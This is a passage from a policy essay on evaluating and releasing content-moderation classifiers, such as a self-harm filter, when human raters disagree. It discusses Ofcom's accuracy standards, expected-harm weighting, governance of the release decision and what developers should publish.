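A narrow deployment makes sense when raters agree on some categories but not others, or when the filter's action is mild enough that mistakes do little harm. In the example with two categories, the company could block answers about methods automatically and keep the filter in shadow mode for answers about getting help. If the company needs some protection in the second category too, it could use the substitute answer there.

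Ofcom is introducing detection technology in stages. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), a statement by the UK's online safety minister, describes a draft code put before Parliament in November 2026. The code recommends that relevant platforms use technology to find images of child sexual abuse that nobody has previously identified. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on extending such technology to a wider range of harms. The statement doesn't mention agreement among reviewers, but reviewers will probably agree more often about these images than about hateful speech, for example.

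Under the same package, platforms would keep suspected illegal content out of children's recommendations while they assess it. If the content turns out to be legal, the mistake has delayed its spread among children, which is much easier to put right than a ban on the person who posted it.

People should also check more of a classifier's results when there is more doubt about it. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* says that platforms matching uploads against known intimate images are likely to need people to recheck more of the results when they have less confidence in them. On this approach, the company would recheck a larger share of flags on answers about getting help than on answers about methods.

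When raters disagree, whether to be lenient or strict depends on which mistake does more harm. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest moderating more leniently where people disagree, to keep political debates alive. That is sensible if wrongly silencing someone is worse than leaving up a nasty post. If we rate the harm of wrongful silencing at 10 and the harm of leaving up a nasty post at 2, a post that splits raters evenly has an expected harm of 5 if removed and 1 if left up. For the company's self-harm filter the ratings are reversed, so an answer that splits raters evenly has an expected harm of 5 if left up and 1 if blocked.

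Their raters also choose an action instead of a category of harm. The options are to remove a post, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or show it to more people, so each rater has to weigh free speech against safety on every post. The company could ask its raters whether to block an answer, replace it, add a helpline number or leave it alone. Raters A and B disagree about whether the answer to the 16-year-old is harmful, but they might both accept it if it also gently suggested talking to a trusted adult. If so, the company could add that suggestion without deciding who was right about harm.

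A full release should require that the classifier beats the fallback under every plausible set of labels, and that the developer can correct wrong decisions and will keep measuring errors after release. It shouldn't require a particular kappa, because 0.54 may be enough for a first filter that triggers a mild action, while 0.85 may be too low if all the raters share a background and overlook the same harm.

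### What standards and law require

UK regulators ask developers detailed questions about labels, but their published drafts set no minimum level of agreement. Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026), published in May, covers technology that detects terrorism and child sexual abuse content. Such technology must be accredited before Ofcom can order a platform to use it. The government published the final version, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), on September 4.

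Under the draft, assessors score the evidence a developer submits. Each answer earns 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 if it has notable limitations, and 0 if it is missing or misleading. The developer needs at least 80 out of 100 for its performance tests and at least 40 for every other objective. It also needs at least 60 for each of four broader principles, and 60 overall.

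One of the draft's objectives concerns dataset quality. Another is that developers should, where possible, check the technology against expert human judgment, "particularly in complex or nuanced cases". Experts are most likely to disagree with each other in those cases, but the draft doesn't specify how much disagreement would make the check meaningless.

Ofcom's *Technical information relating to minimum standards of accuracy proposals* (2026) gives examples of questions assessors might ask. One is how the developer validated its labels and whether several moderators took part. A process with multiple checks by a diverse group of moderators could earn 5 points, while one with limited checks and possibly inconsistent labels could earn 1. Another question covers bias in labelling. For full marks, the developer's practices should align with ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report from the standards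 body ISO.

These scores reward good procedure, which is valuable but can still end in low agreement. A developer could have a diverse group check every label, find a kappa of 0.2, and arguably still earn full marks for the process. A developer could also pass with poor labels. In the examples, the dataset objective has three questions, so the required 40 out of 100 means 6 points out of 15. A developer could get 5 points for choosing its data well, 1 for inconsistent labels and 0 for failing to keep the data up to date. It would then need strong answers elsewhere to reach 60 for technical performance as a whole.

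The false-positive rate is the only measure Ofcom makes mandatory, though it also expects evidence on other relevant measures, such as the miss rate. Even the false-positive rate depends on how the disputed labels are resolved. The new filter's rate would be 2.1 percent in world A and 0.6 percent in world B, compared with 7.9 and 5.6 percent for the old filter. On this measure alone, the new filter is better in both worlds, including the one where it is worse overall because it misses so much. Ofcom's emphasis on false positives is understandable, because it can order a platform to scan private messages for child abuse content, and a wrong flag there exposes an innocent person's messages.

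A fixed minimum for agreement would be hard to apply. According to Ofcom's *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to our December 2024 Technology Notices Consultation* (2026), the National Crime Agency asked for test sets with an explicit ratio of harmless to illegal content, but Ofcom's advice does not require a fixed ratio or a particular dataset. Since kappa varies with that ratio, two developers could report very different kappas for raters of equal skill. Ofcom also acknowledges that terrorism content can require nuanced judgments about context, so a single minimum for terrorism and child abuse content might be too strict for one and too lenient for the other.

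Ofcom faced the same choice between principles and numbers in its 2025 proposals for platforms to detect fraud and other illegal content automatically. Smith (2025) notes in the internet law blog post *Ofcom's proactive technology measures* that Ofcom called its approach "principles-based" because it described a process for evaluating technology without setting concrete parameters. Smith is concerned because human rights law requires clear and certain rules when the state has platforms block speech. A minimum kappa would be clear, but it would lead to the wrong decision about either the company's first release or its replacement. Requiring developers to publish their agreement figures and compare the classifier with the fallback would be nearly as clear and much more useful.

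*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, asked for comments by March 31, 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft set of practices for testing language models. The practices are voluntary, so they don't require any particular level of agreement. In a companion document, AI 800-3, NIST used 22 language models and three benchmarks to test statistical models that estimate the uncertainty of a benchmark score and the difficulty of each item. Developers could adapt the approach to labels by estimating how much of the variation comes from the raters, much as Borgohain and Mariathas did for physicians. But low uncertainty doesn't make a score accurate if the answer key is wrong.

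### Who should decide

UK law separates two decisions that companies often combine. Ofcom, or a body it appoints, first decides whether a technology is accurate enough to be accredited, using standards that a minister approves on Ofcom's advice. Ofcom then decides whether requiring a particular service to use the technology is necessary and proportionate. Ofcom says accreditation doesn't assess the risks of a specific deployment, such as on an encrypted service.

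The company could divide the work in a similar way. Someone who didn't build the filter would report on the labels, the rater agreement and the range of plausible error rates. A senior manager would then decide whether to release the filter and for which actions. The team that built it shouldn't decide how heavily to weigh a miss or a false alarm, because it could choose weights that favor its own work. Ofcom would also want someone senior enough to sign off each application for accreditation, though it recognizes that a signature doesn't guarantee accuracy.

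Clinicians should have a large say in judging how harmful each kind of error is, since they know the most about what dangerous advice can do. They have less claim to decide how much privacy a 16-year-old should have from their parents. For questions like that, the company could consult young people, parents and people who have lived with self-harm, and then have the policy owner make and explain the decision. For political content, Chakraborti and colleagues would go further and take the labels from a representative sample of the public. Their pilot used few annotators, so it is too early to say whether this would work for a whole country.

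The company should also record what would change its decision. If it blocks the replacement because it can't tell world A from world B, it should list the 60 outputs that need another label and say who will label them. Otherwise, the replacement could easily stay blocked after the reason for blocking it is gone.

### What to publish

Developers often publish too little for outsiders to check any of this. *Ofcom publishes first post OSA assessment of the tech sector*, a summary by the UK trade association techUK, reports that Ofcom found many platforms' risk assessments gave limited detail on how their moderation systems work or are tested.

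Besides the agreement figures recommended earlier, the company should publish its guideline, the safeguard it compared the filter with, and error rates as ranges that reflect the disagreement. For the new filter, it could report that between 20 and 45 percent of harmful answers get through, and that between 67 and 92 percent of flags are correct. Those ranges are much more informative than a single figure based on a majority vote. The company should also publish the costs it assumed and any rulings on contested answers, so that people who disagree with the decision can see where they differ.

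After release, the company should report on appeals. Ofcom's *Vet Your Vendor*, a list of questions for companies buying age-check technology, suggests asking about the rate of appeals, the share upheld, the time they take and the accuracy of decisions. The same four figures would be useful for a safety filter if the company also published its own checks of blocked and allowed answers.

Publishing the labels themselves would let outsiders test other classifiers on the same items. Chakraborti and colleagues want platforms in each region to share one training set and test their classifiers on a held-out part of it, which would allow direct comparisons between companies. They note that platforms instead tend to report a "proactive detection rate", usually the share of removed content that the platform found before a user reported it. A platform can have a very high rate while missing most harmful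 content, if users rarely report what it misses.

Real conversations about self-harm are too private to publish, even with names removed. The company could release invented examples that raise the same disputes and let outside auditors see the originals under strict conditions. It should still keep some outputs secret for testing.
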